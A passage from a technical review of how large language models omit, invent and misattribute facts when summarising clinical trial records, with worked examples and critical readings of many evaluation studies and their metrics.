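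The calculation assumes that somebody checks every flag properly. The very loose threshold produces 618 flags, including correct ones. If the reviewers have time for only 330 and take them in no particular order, they will find about 26 of the 50 events, fewer than with the strict threshold. Checking the highest-scoring flags first would avoid this, because the first 330 would be the ones the loose threshold produces. Systems that answer only yes or no don't provide scores to rank by. Even with enough time, reviewers who find a real event in only one flag out of 13 may start to skim. If they wrongly dismiss more than one in six of the real events, they will find fewer than the 40 that careful reviewers would find at the medium threshold.

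Changing a prompt's wording can also change how readily a model flags text, as moving a threshold does. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had a language model look for wrong statements in 300 clinical texts, about half of which contained one. When the prompt also told it to check for completeness, the model flagged 97% of the flawed texts instead of 88%, but it also flagged 73% of the error-free texts instead of 53%. It became no better at telling the two groups apart, so reporting only the result for flawed texts would wrongly suggest that the system had improved.

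### Checking only the flagged records

In routine use, reviewers mostly open the records that the system has flagged. At the medium threshold they would confirm 40 events and know of no others, so the measured sensitivity would be 40 out of 40, or 100%. If two of the ten missed participants later go into hospital and the sites report them, the measured sensitivity falls to 40 out of 42, or 95%, while the true sensitivity is still 80%. The strict threshold would also have a measured sensitivity of 100% at first, although its true sensitivity is 60%. Reviewers can detect the gap between measured and true sensitivity only by checking the unflagged records, or at least a random sample of them.

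The same bias affects research on omissions. Lin and colleagues generated 25 hospital summaries with Gemini 2.5 Pro and had two clinicians review the ten likeliest omissions that the OmitEHR tool proposed for each. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.64 of the ten. The clinicians confirmed only 3.32 of the ten that a rival tool proposed for the same summaries. Had the team used only the rival tool, the summaries would have looked more complete. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that neither number includes every omission, because finding them all would have required the clinicians to read about 580 sentences per admission.

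A filter can hide misses in a similar way. Guillot and colleagues drew their 50 test notes from the 4,762 that remained after filtering. The filter had excluded nursing notes, so an event that appeared only in a nursing note was counted as neither found nor missed.

### How often summaries leave facts out

The measurements below all come from the records of ordinary patients, not trial participants, and each counts something different.

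| Study | Records | Model | Omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | 100 emergency visits, San Francisco, 2012–2023 | GPT-4 | In 47% of summaries, as judged by two physicians each |
| Kahl and colleagues | 147 chart summaries with written feedback, San Diego, 2024 | GPT-4 | 46 comments from ten physicians, against 5 on hallucinations |
| Lin and colleagues | 25 hospital admissions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 per summary confirmed by at least one clinician, 2.84 by both |
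| *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* | Ward-round records on acute poisoning | GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.45 and 1.62 per record, against 0.68 for physicians |

Kahl and colleagues also cite an omission rate of 3.45% from an earlier study of 450 notes. This is much lower than 47%, but the two figures may be compatible. If each relevant fact had a 3.45% chance of being omitted, a note with 18 such facts would have a 47% chance of missing at least one. The comments in their own study can't be used to calculate an omission rate, because the physicians wrote down only what they happened to notice.

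The poisoning study compared two models, both more recent than GPT-4, with physicians. The physicians left things out about half as often as the models, but models and physicians did not differ significantly in how often they made things up. Omission is therefore a clearer weakness of these models than fabrication.

Few studies rate how serious these errors are. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist, cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation in which only one analysed the risk to patients. Williams and colleagues had an emergency physician score each error in the GPT-4 summaries from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death). The omissions averaged 0.67, but two scored 4, for potential permanent harm. One summary left out that staff had activated the stroke team, and the other left out an eye pressure measurement. The average probably understates the danger in a trial,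 because the study included only patients well enough to go home from the emergency department. The most common omissions were physical examination findings, which can matter more in a trial. A heart murmur, for example, may hardly matter on the day of discharge but be the first sign of a new drug's toxicity.

The ratings are also less reliable than they appear. Fox and colleagues found that two language models barely agreed on which facts were important (a kappa of 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A different pair of models, given written criteria and a different set of facts, reached 0.66. Their companion study, *One note in three* (2026), examined commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations. It graded most of its verified findings as clinically consequential, but it had already discarded much of the less important material, so the grades don't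 show how severe scribes' errors typically are.

### Asking a second model to find the gaps

A second language model may not catch what the first one left out. Fox and colleagues tested this on consultation notes that they had checked against the transcripts. They damaged notes by removing, adding or altering one fact, then had a checking model score the damaged and intact versions. Across eight versions of the checker, the damaged note scored lower 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50–63% of the time when one was missing. Ties counted as half, so chance would give 50%.

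In practice, a checker has no complete copy of the note to compare against. The best of the checkers that gave a numerical score flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues say this is because the question "is anything missing?" gives a model no text to examine. They got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. It still missed most omissions, and it did poorly when another part of the note repeated the missing fact. The choice of model also matters. One of the original prompts flagged about 20% of omissions with few false alarms when the team ran it on a Gemini model. The team's own commercial checker did little better than chance on omissions.

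*Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (Stewart-Evans, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports an even worse result, for errors that were present in the text. The team was doing a scoping review, a broad survey of the literature, on health goals in urban planning, and one member had already extracted data from the documents into a spreadsheet. The team inserted deliberate errors into the entries for ten documents and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since superseded, to check the spreadsheet against the originals. It detected 2 of the 39 errors (5%).

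The system approved nine of ten wrong publication dates and all seven wrong descriptions of a policy's type. It noticed one of four sentences inserted at random. It also missed every case where the team had swapped entries between columns or documents, and cited page numbers to support the misplaced entries.

When the team had the model extract the data itself, using detailed instructions, it got the author, year and title right for all ten documents but did much worse on open-ended items, such as a policy's strengths and weaknesses. Across all items, checking only its output would have shown that more than 90% of what it extracted was right, but not that it had found less than 25% of what the human reviewer had found.

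The 5% is not an estimate for trial data, because the documents were policy papers, the team used one model on ten of them, and the prompts were deliberately unrefined. The model also had to check five documents and many columns in one request. A current model that compared one laboratory report with one form would probably do much better. But the planted errors have close equivalents in a trial, such as a wrong visit date, a value in the wrong field or one participant's result in another's row. The wrong dates are the most worrying, because a date needs little interpretation and the model had extracted the years correctly when asked to do so. For simple fields, it may be safer to have a model extract the value without access to the existing entry, then have ordinary software compare the two.

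## Hallucinated findings: statements the records do not support

A summary can also contain findings that appear in no record, such as participant 1042's "biopsy-confirmed hepatitis". These statements are hard to notice because they are usually plausible. Doctors sometimes confirm hepatitis with a biopsy, for example.

### How an invented biopsy gets into a summary

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation, based on the prompt (including any records in it) and the text generated so far. Software then picks one of the more likely continuations.

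Suppose a model has written "ALT rose to 190 U/L at week 9, consistent with immune-related hepatitis". It could safely end the sentence there, but medical texts often continue with "confirmed by", and the name of a test has to follow those words. "Biopsy" becomes likely because published reports often describe patients who had one. Nothing in this process checks the word against the participant's file. The file influences the probabilities, usually strongly, but patterns from training have more influence when the file contains no relevant information.

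The model then uses the invented word, along with the rest of the text so far, to predict the words that follow. The next sentence may recommend steroids "given the biopsy findings", and the two statements will seem to support each other.

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, distinguish three origins of hallucinations. In confusion, no continuation is much more probable than the others, but the model produces one anyway. In confabulation, the model gives a high probability to something false. In contamination, the training text contained the falsehood. An example from British general practice looks like confusion. According to *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a system variously implied that Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate, contained the blood thinner clopidogrel,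 was a calcium channel blocker, or was an opioid. A single false fact learned in training would probably have produced the same error each time.

Models can fill gaps in a record with invented values. *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* describes a hospital tool in Taiwan that, during testing, sometimes supplied an average body temperature that nobody had documented. The developers tightened the prompt and had nurses check every note, but still considered the risk unacceptable, so they stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the recorded values directly.

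A model may also fail to mention that records conflict. If one note gives participant 1042's ALT as 190 and another gives 109 because of a typing error, the model may repeat either number or write "ALT between 109 and 190".

The prompt can also presuppose a finding. "What did the liver biopsy show?" implies that there was a biopsy, and a model is more likely to give a result than to correct the question. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review, cites research in which models gave detailed responses to fabricated clinical inputs in up to 82% of cases. A template with a required "biopsy result" field could have the same effect. It is safer to ask whether the file records a biopsy, and to allow "not recorded" as an answer.

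### Invention, distortion, over-generalisation and unsupported inference

| Type | Output on participant 1042 | What the file holds |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | "A biopsy confirmed hepatitis" | No biopsy |
| Distortion | "CT at week 12 showed pneumonitis" | "Pneumonitis considered, CT clear" |
| Over-generalisation | "ALT has been persistently high" | One normal value and one high value |
| Unsupported inference | "The study drug has caused hepatitis" | A raised ALT, with no cause recorded |

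Ruling out the invented biopsy takes longer than correcting the distortion, because the reviewer has to search the whole file to be sure it records no biopsy.

Summaries often over-generalise, and researchers don't always count it. Clinical Trials Arena's *Hallucinations in AI-generated medical summaries remain a grave concern* reports a pilot study in which GPT-4o and Llama-3, both long superseded, each summarised 50 medical notes. Of GPT-4o's 50 summaries, 21 contained incorrect information and all 50 contained statements that the researchers considered too general.

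Unsupported inferences are the hardest to judge, since medicine depends on inference. Most physicians would accept that an ALT of 190 implies some liver injury, but few would accept that it shows the cause. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* tested plain-language heart scan reports and found one hallucination in 60 reports, an unsupported inference that a patient needed a pacemaker because of an isolated fault in the heart's electrical conduction. Even if a later biopsy shows that the drug did injure participant 1042's liver, the earlier sentence presented a guess as a finding.

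### Two hundred trials summarised for three audiences

Most measurements of hallucination use hospital notes or exam questions, but *Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) used 200 completed trials with posted results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry: 146 in cancer, 34 in mental health and 20 in type 2 diabetes. (Robert Williams of the University of Texas is not the Williams who led the emergency department study in the previous section.) GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all since superseded, each summarised every trial for healthcare providers, for patients, and for payers such as insurers, producing 1,800 summaries of 150 to 200 words. The models received seven fields from each registry entry and were told to use nothing else and to acknowledge missing data.

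One annotator scored 51 of the summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful). The lowest average, 1.55, was for unsupported claims, meaning claims that go beyond the trial's data. Factual accuracy averaged 2.29, while the balance between favourable and unfavourable results and the handling of statistics both averaged about 2.7. The instruction to stay within the record had not been enough to prevent unsupported claims. One reason may be that none of the seven fields was a list of adverse events, although under the scoring scheme, summaries for providers were supposed to represent these events accurately.

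Press coverage has attached a figure of 45% to this study. The figure does not appear in the paper, but it may have come from the paper's scores. If whole-number scores from 1 to 3 average 1.55, at least 45% of them must be 1s, and as many as 73% could be. (With no 3s, 45% would be 1s and 55% would be 2s. Each 3 must be offset by an extra 1 to keep the average the same.) It is therefore fair to say that at least 45% of the 51 summaries contained a clear violation. The 45% is not the share of claims that were unsupported, nor a rate the study found across all 1,800 summaries. With only 51 summaries, sampling error alone could move it by about 14 percentage points either way, and a second annotator might have scored them differently.

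The benchmark covers published results for whole trials. A model that summarises one participant's file works from messier text and may do better or worse.

### A gain of 0.013

Williams also tried to reduce the problem by giving the models ten related research abstracts as background for each trial. A small language model estimated the probability that the registry entry supported each sentence in the 1,800 original summaries and their new versions. The faithfulness score, which is the share of sentences with a probability above 0.5, rose by 1.3 percentage points (P < 0.0001).

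A rise of 0.013 is 1.3 percentage points. If a summary has eight sentences, about one extra sentence passes the test in every ten summaries. The P-value answers a different question, namely how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if the abstracts had no effect. It depends on the size of the gain relative to its standard error, and the standard error shrinks as the number of pairs grows:

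standard error = standard deviation of the differences ÷ √(number of pairs)

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.12 (an invented figure). With 1,800 pairs, the standard error is 0.0028, so the gain is 4.6 standard errors and P is far below 0.0001. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 0.017, so the same gain is less than one standard error and not significant. Williams used a rank-based test, but sample size affects it in much the same way. The test treated the 1,800 pairs as independent, although nine came from each trial and shared the same ten abstracts, so the true P-value is probably larger.

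A more serious problem is that the automated scorer couldn't detect unsupported claims, which were the main failure. Its estimates of support had almost no correlation (−0.06) with the annotator's scores for these claims, so the gain doesn't show that they became rarer. They may even have become more common, because the abstracts gave the models material that was not in the registry entry.

### Checking a summary claim by claim

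A single score for a whole summary doesn't indicate which statement is wrong. Claim-level checking tries to find it in four steps:

1. Split the summary into claims that each state one fact.
2. Search the records for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. Label the claim supported, contradicted or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the passages neither support nor contradict it.
4. Combine the labels into a score, or send the problem claims to a reviewer.

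Language models usually carry out the splitting and the labelling. Suppose the summary of participant 1042 is: "ALT was normal before treatment and rose to 190 U/L at week 9. A biopsy confirmed hepatitis. CT at week 12 showed pneumonitis." A checker might produce this:

| Claim | Best passage found | Checker's label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALT was normal before treatment | Week 6: ALT normal | Supported | Unsupported |
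| ALT was 190 U/L at week 9 | Week 9: ALT 190 U/L | Supported | Supported |
| A biopsy confirmed hepatitis | Week 9: ALT 190 U/L | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| CT at week 12 showed pneumonitis | "Pneumonitis considered, CT clear" | Contradicted | Contradicted |

The checker gets the first claim wrong, because Week 6 was six weeks into treatment and the file contains no earlier value. A medical monitor who believes the liver was healthy at the start will be more likely to blame the drug.

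The checker gives a score of 50%, although only 25% of the claims are supported. Even an accurate score can mislead, because a summary with 30 claims would still score 97% if one of them were an invented biopsy. For safety data, it seems better to send every unsupported diagnosis to a reviewer than to accept any summary that scores above a set threshold.

*MARCH* (2026) describes a variant in which the checking model is given a question instead of the claim, such as "What was the ALT before treatment?", and has to answer from the documents or reply "Cannot answer". The system can then compare that answer with the claim. This stops the claimed value from influencing the checker, although the checker could still mistakenly answer with the week-6 result.

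### How well the checkers do

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested claim-level checking on the hospital records of 100 patients from a public intensive-care database. An open model, Llama 3.1 70B, summarised the hospital stays, split its summaries into claims and labelled each claim. One summary stated that a patient had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The checker found nursing notes that gave a planned procedure as the reason, and labelled the claim "not supported".

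Three clinicians also labelled each of 13,290 statements, some from the AI summaries and some from the physicians' originals. For the AI summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of whole sentences and 88.8% of single claims. The clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. The paper's abstract compares VeriFact's 92.7% for sentences with the clinicians' 88.5% for claims. On claims alone, VeriFact and the clinicians were about level. Even that comparison favours VeriFact, because a consensus is less erratic than any one clinician and so is easier to agree with.

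Most statements in the AI summaries were correct, which also makes high agreement easier. When at least one clinician chose "not supported", the clinicians agreed only about a third of the time. In the configuration that Chung and colleagues examined most closely, the checker never labelled a sentence from an AI summary "not addressed". That is the natural label for an invented biopsy, although the checker could still have labelled such a sentence "not supported".

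Errors also arose before the labelling. For example, the model took a sentence that listed several tests and negative findings, and extracted the claim that an ultrasound of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. Retrieval mattered more than any other setting. Agreement rose as the system retrieved more facts for each claim, and was still rising at 50, the most the hardware allowed. The order of the evidence and how the system presented its dates made little difference. Chung and colleagues take this to mean that the judging model was insensitive to time, so it might well miss an error like the pre-treatment ALT. VeriFact also can't detect omissions. Because it treats the record as true, it will count a false claim as supported when clinicians have copied the same mistake from note to note.

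A passage can also support a claim that is medically wrong. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *MedRAGChecker*, give the example "Aspirin is safe for children with viral infections". Their text checker put the probability of support at 0.93, because the retrieved passages didn't mention Reye's syndrome, a rare and dangerous reaction. The system therefore adds a knowledge graph, a database of known relations between drugs, diseases and side effects, which gave the aspirin claim a score of only 0.05. If the text score is above 0.7 and the graph score below 0.3, the system combines them:

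logit(combined) = β × logit(text) + (1 − β) × logit(graph), where logit(p) = ln[p ÷ (1 − p)]

The combined score for aspirin was 0.18, so the claim failed. These numbers imply a β of about 0.26, which gives the graph nearly three times the weight of the text. In all other cases the system uses the text score alone. Where the text checker and the combined system disagreed, human annotators sided with the combined system somewhat more often (69.8% of the time, against 63.4% for the text checker).

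Knowledge graphs suit general medical questions better than trial files. A graph may include the fact that checkpoint inhibitors can cause hepatitis, but it doesn't show whether participant 1042 had a biopsy. If anything, it would make an invented finding about that participant look more plausible.

Ji and colleagues also measured different hallucination rates with different graphs, 34.2% with the smaller and 25.2% with the larger. They attribute the gap to coverage, since the smaller graph contained 62.7% of the pairs of terms in the claims and the larger contained 94.2%. However, they applied the 0.7 and 0.3 cut-offs only with the larger graph. Without the cut-offs, their listed results for each model, as labelled by their own small checkers, average about 21% for the smaller graph and 20% for the larger. Coverage may therefore explain much less of the gap than they suggest.

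### From 31% to 0.3%

The most striking result on trial data comes from CHECK, the system that Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues built. They put 15 questions about each of 100 trials to Llama 3.3 70B, since superseded, and a second copy of the model judged the 1,500 answers against a database of trial summaries. The rate depended on what the first copy had received:

| The model received | Fact | Hallucination | Coverage gap | Judging error |
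|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the trial's title | 38% | 31% | 29% | 2% |
| The raw registry record | 78% | 3.6% | 16% | 2.4% |
| A curated summary of the record | 97% | 0.3% | 2% | 0.7% |

The 31% rate is for questions about eligibility, statistics and side effects that the model had to answer from a title alone. A sponsor would normally supply the record, so the relevant improvement is from 3.6% to 0.3%. The curated summaries also used almost the same 15 headings as the questions, so the model could often answer by finding the right heading and rewording the text below it.

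The reference was not independent either, because Llama models had written the curated summaries that formed the judge's database. If a summary contained a mistake and the model repeated it, the judge would count the answer as a fact. Human reviewers checked samples of the summaries and the judge's decisions, but such checks can miss errors. In the paper's own example, a trial treated 11 children with brain tumours and had no comparison group. The generated conclusion calls the trial "successful in demonstrating the efficacy and safety" of the treatment, which a trial of that design could hardly demonstrate.

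CHECK counted an answer as a hallucination only if the database contradicted it. It called an answer a "coverage gap" if the database neither supported nor contradicted it. Participant 1042's invented biopsy would be a coverage gap if the file didn't mention biopsies. If every gap were a hallucination, the rate would have fallen from 60% to 2.3%, a 26-fold reduction instead of a 100-fold one. Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues think many of the gaps with the raw record were true statements too detailed for the database, and gaps with the title alone were more often hallucinations.

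CHECK also has a classifier that needs no database. It runs each answer through five language models and measures their confidence in each word and how much they disagree, on the theory that models predict facts more consistently than hallucinations. The classifier was 91% accurate on trial questions, but most of the test answers were factual, and it caught only 66% of the 82 hallucinated ones.

### Why the rates can't be ranked

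| Source | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---:|---|
| Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues | 0.3–31% | Answers that the database contradicted |
| Study cited by Williams | 1.47% | Hallucinated sentences in a clinical summarisation study |
| Ji and colleagues | 25.2–34.2% | Claims that the checker labelled contradicted |
| Clinical Trials Arena | 42% | GPT-4o summaries with incorrect information |
| Williams | At least 45% | Summaries with a clear violation for unsupported claims |

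The rates in this table are not directly comparable, so they do not show that CHECK is 150 times safer than the models in Williams's benchmark. One rate is for single answers and the other is for whole summaries. As with omissions, a low rate per sentence can mean a high rate per summary (1.47% becomes about 26% for 20 sentences, if the errors are independent). The definitions also differ, and an invented biopsy would count as a violation for Williams but a coverage gap for CHECK. The source texts, models and judges differ too, and the results of Ji and colleagues show that changing only the checker can move a rate by several points. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, does not pool their results, for similar reasons.

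Comparisons within one study are safer, but small samples limit them. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis* tested recent models on patients' questions about a hip disease, with 36 responses per model in each language. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest hallucination rate and Gemini 3.1 Pro had no hallucinations, but the differences between models weren't statistically significant. With no hallucinations in 36 responses, the true rate could be as high as about 8%.

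### AI-written safety narratives and study reports

A safety narrative is a short account of one participant's adverse event for a trial's final report, so it is close to what a medical monitor reads. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*, a 2025 conference abstract, Cossio and Pazos had Google's Gemini write narratives from 30 published case reports of side effects of the diabetes drug semaglutide. The narratives averaged 7.5 out of 10 for quality. The lowest score, 6.4, was for the clarity of the participant's treatment group and the dates of treatment, which are central to judging whether the drug caused the event. The abstract gives no hallucination rate, and published case reports are tidier than a participant's file.

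*Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (Eser, Gozin and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model now well out of date. The tool drafted summaries of laboratory and animal studies for two applications to begin human trials. One experienced writer reviewed the drafts, and accuracy scored above 89% in every section. But the drafts described adverse effects that no study had reported, and gave a "no observed adverse effect level", a safe dose derived from animal studies, for experiments done outside living animals. They also confused an onset time of 7 hours with one of 11, and an increase with a decrease.

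The paper nevertheless reports no critical errors. This is hard to reconcile with its own definition, which gives omitting a mandatory analysis of dose formulations as an example of a critical error. Its list of deficiencies puts the omission rate for that analysis at 100%. Half of the team works for the tool's vendor and the other half for Takeda, the drug company that supplied the applications.

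Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *InformGen* that their system for drafting trial consent forms achieved over 90% factual accuracy, compared with 57–82% for GPT-4o alone. The higher figure includes manual corrections, so it doesn't show how accurate the system's own drafts were.

The drug company MSD had an outside firm, Resaro, test its tool for writing clinical study reports, the full accounts of completed trials. AI Verify Foundation's *MSD X Resaro* (2025) describes the test but gives no hallucination rate. The test covered one report on a publicly available trial. The testers had no direct access to the protocol and results tables that the tool had used, so they reconstructed this source material from the finished report. An invented detail could therefore have ended up in the reconstructed material and been counted as supported. A language model did the first check and human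 reviewers verified the passages it flagged, so they were unlikely to notice a hallucination that the model had missed.

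## Source-attribution errors: the wrong record, visit, person or document

A true statement with the wrong source is still a failure in a trial, because inspectors and monitors have to trace each value back to the record where it began. A wrong link can also lead someone to change correct data. Suppose the sponsor's database correctly lists participant 1042's ALT as 190 U/L at week 9, but an AI summary links the number to the week-6 report. A monitor who follows the link finds a normal ALT and queries the site. A coordinator in a hurry may then wrongly change the 190, removing evidence of a real liver problem from the database.

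A link to the wrong document wastes the reviewer's time even if nobody changes anything. The reviewer can't tell from the link whether the value came from another record or from no record at all, and may have to search the whole file to find out.

### Eight ways to get the source wrong

| Error | Output on participant 1042 | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source doesn't exist | "ALT 190 U/L", citing a liver specialist's letter | The file contains no such letter |
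| Real source, no support | "ALT 190 U/L", citing the week-12 note | The note doesn't mention ALT |
| Partial support | "ALT normal at week 6 and 190 U/L at week 9", citing the week-9 report | The report covers only the second half |
| Wrong participant | "ALT 190 U/L", citing participant 1024's report | Another person had the same result |
| Wrong visit | "ALT 190 U/L at week 9", citing the week-6 report | The value at week 6 was normal |
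| Wrong version | "ALT 190 U/L", citing a draft report | The laboratory later issued a final one |
| Relative's condition | "History of colitis", citing the family history | The brother has colitis |
| Summary in place of the original | "ALT 190 U/L", citing last month's AI summary | The laboratory report is the source record |

Invented sources are the easiest attribution errors to catch, because software can check whether a document with that name exists in the file. They are a greater risk when a model writes from memory. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, a study of references in neurocritical care, tested models on ten topics without retrieval, and lists as a limitation that this doesn't reflect a well-designed working system.

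Attributing a result to the wrong participant is hard to catch. If a summary gives participant 1024's "ALT 190 U/L" as another participant's result and cites 1024's report, a checker that compares only the wording will accept it, because the report contains those words. The checker also has to compare the participant number, the visit date and the report version.

*Prompt matters*, an evaluation of chatbots' answers about Peyronie's disease, classified citations by whether the source was the right one and whether it contained the information. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds a third criterion, whether the source is adequate for the reader's purpose. An old AI summary fails only this last criterion. It exists and contains the number, but if its ALT value is wrong, a new summary that cites it will repeat the error, and the two will appear to confirm each other.

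### Where the wrong source gets in

Many of these systems split documents into short passages, or chunks, and convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then fetch the chunks closest in meaning to the question. Each of these steps can separate a fact from its source. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes this method as the most common way to build retrieval.

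Splitting a document into chunks can separate a piece of information from the text that shows whom or what it refers to. A laboratory report may have the participant number and date at the top of the first page and the ALT result on the second. If the software cuts between them, the chunk with the ALT result has neither the participant number nor the date. A cut can also separate the heading "Family history" from the line "colitis, diagnosed at 34", which then looks like the participant's own diagnosis.

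The damage is repairable if the software stores the participant number, visit, section heading and document version with each chunk. If it stores only the text, later steps cannot reliably identify its source. The identifiers also let the system exclude all other participants' records before it searches, which is safer than relying on the right person's records to rank highest.

A search can return the wrong document when there are near-duplicates. The week-6 and week-9 laboratory reports come from the same template and may differ only in the date and a few results. A search for "liver tests" will probably rank them about equally, although only one contains the abnormal value. Drafts and final versions are even more alike, as are notes with copied paragraphs.

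The system then merges the chunks into one prompt. Software that removes repeated paragraphs to save space may keep the text of the first copy but the date of the last. The model may also pair a value from one chunk with a date from a neighbouring one, particularly if nothing marks where one document ends and the next begins.

Some systems add citations only after the model has written its answer, by linking each sentence to the passage that resembles it most. This search nearly always finds a passage, so a sentence about a liver biopsy that never happened can be linked to a real note about the liver.

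### What a citation can and cannot prove

A citation may show only a passage that agrees with a fact, though readers tend to assume it shows where the model got the fact. If a discharge letter repeats participant 1042's week-9 ALT of 190, the model may copy the number from the letter while the system cites the laboratory report. The report does support the claim, and an inspector would prefer to see it cited.

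A reviewer can check whether a passage supports a claim by reading the two side by side, but this doesn't show whether the model used that passage to write the claim. Each word comes from a calculation inside the model, which every passage in the prompt and everything the model learned in training may influence. If asked which passage it used, the model may give a wrong answer to that too.

A tester can delete the cited passage and run the system again. If the ALT value of 190 disappears from the answer, the passage probably mattered. If the value remains, the model may have taken it from the letter this time, so the test doesn't show which source it used in the first run. When a prompt contains two copies of a fact, deleting either one alone may not change the answer, even though the answer depends on having one of them.

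The system can record which passages it put in the prompt. If none of them contained the ALT value but the answer gives one, the model must have generated it without a source. If a passage did contain the ALT value but the answer gives a different one, the search worked and the model made the error.

An inspector checking a single value usually only needs to know whether the cited source supports it. A developer also needs to know whether the model used that source, because a model that guessed correctly for participant 1042 may guess wrongly for the next participant.

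### Citation precision and citation coverage

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claim they accompany. Citation coverage is the share of claims that have at least one supporting citation. Here is a summary with five claims:

| Claim | Citation | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| ALT was normal at week 6 | Week-6 laboratory report | Yes |
| ALT was 190 U/L at week 9 | Week-6 laboratory report | No |
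| A physician considered pneumonitis at week 12 | Week-12 note | Yes |
| The CT was clear | Week-12 note | Yes |
| A brother has colitis | None | – |

Three of the four citations support their claims, so precision is 75%. Three of the five claims have support, so coverage is 60%.

A developer can easily raise one number at the expense of the other. The file has four relevant documents: the two laboratory reports, the week-12 note and the family history. Suppose one version of the system cites a source only for the first claim, and another cites all four documents for every claim:

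| Version | Citations | Supporting citations | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 4 | 3 | 75% | 60% |
| Cites only the first claim | 1 | 1 | 100% | 20% |
| Cites everything each time | 20 | 5 | 25% | 100% |

The last version has perfect coverage, but the reviewer has to open four documents for each claim, which is little better than having no citations.

Some claims need two sources together. "ALT rose from normal to 190 U/L" depends on both laboratory reports, and a scorer that judges each citation separately will reject both. Splitting the claim or judging its citations as a set is better. Both metrics also treat all claims as equally important, although in the original version the one wrong citation is on the only abnormal laboratory result.

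### How often the cited source supports the claim

SourceCheckup, an automated test of medical citations, generates medical questions, has a model answer them with sources, and checks whether the sources support each statement. In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 50–90% of responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, which OpenAI has since superseded, about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

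The two GPT-4o figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in particular answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7^5), but more than half of the real answers were.

The test uses a language model as its judge. In an earlier version of the work, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time. Some of the disagreements may have been the doctors' mistakes. But if the judge mislabelled 12% of supported statements and 12% of unsupported ones, a true unsupported rate of 24% would be measured as 30%.

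These answers cited web pages, so the rates don't apply to a trial file. A system that can cite only documents in the file should rarely cite one that doesn't exist. But a participant's laboratory reports resemble one another much more than web pages do, so a trial system has more chances to cite the wrong one.

*CLINICALTRIALSHUB* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines registry entries from ClinicalTrials.gov with published trial reports and lets readers ask questions about one trial. Clicking on a citation in the answer scrolls the report to the source sentence and highlights it. An interim report and a final report may both refer to one registration, so the system shows all the linked records and extracts data from each article separately, which at least keeps their numbers apart.

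To choose a model for the question-answering feature, Park and colleagues used 100 medical examples from an existing benchmark. A judge approved an answer only if the supplied document supported every sentence that needed support. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.897, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.767 and GPT-5.1 0.680. The judges included the same three models, but the Claude judge rated Gemini higher than the Gemini judge did, so favouritism doesn't explain the result.

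The scores probably overstate how well all three models perform. The team selected the 100 examples with the shortest answers out of 236, and shorter answers have fewer sentences that can fail. The test also checked whether the document as a whole supported an answer, but not whether each citation led to the right sentence. Seven medical professionals and researchers later rated the chatbot's answers 4.86 out of 5, but these ratings are opinions about the answers and don't measure how often the links were wrong.

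A highlighted sentence makes checking quick, but it can also mislead. In participant 1042's file, the highlight might cover "colitis, diagnosed at 34" while the heading "Family history" is off the screen, so a reviewer could mistake a relative's colitis for the participant's.

### Negation, time and other people's illnesses

The brother's colitis is the kind of error that Stinard (2026), in *ClinicalBench*, set out to measure. The benchmark has 400 questions about 43 patients from MIMIC-IV, a research database of hospital records. Stinard, an emergency physician, also built a system to answer them. It labels every fact as present, absent, possible, family history and so on, keeps the label through retrieval, and selects facts to suit the type of question. For a question about current illnesses, for instance, it filters out past ones. With Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, five of the nine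 categories came out like this:

| Category | Questions | Correct with no records | Correct with the labelling system |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Negation | 110 | 44.5% | 81.8% |
| Current state | 50 | 26.0% | 70.0% |
| Order of events | 40 | 7.5% | 62.5% |
| Duration | 30 | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Family history | 30 | 3.3% | 56.7% |

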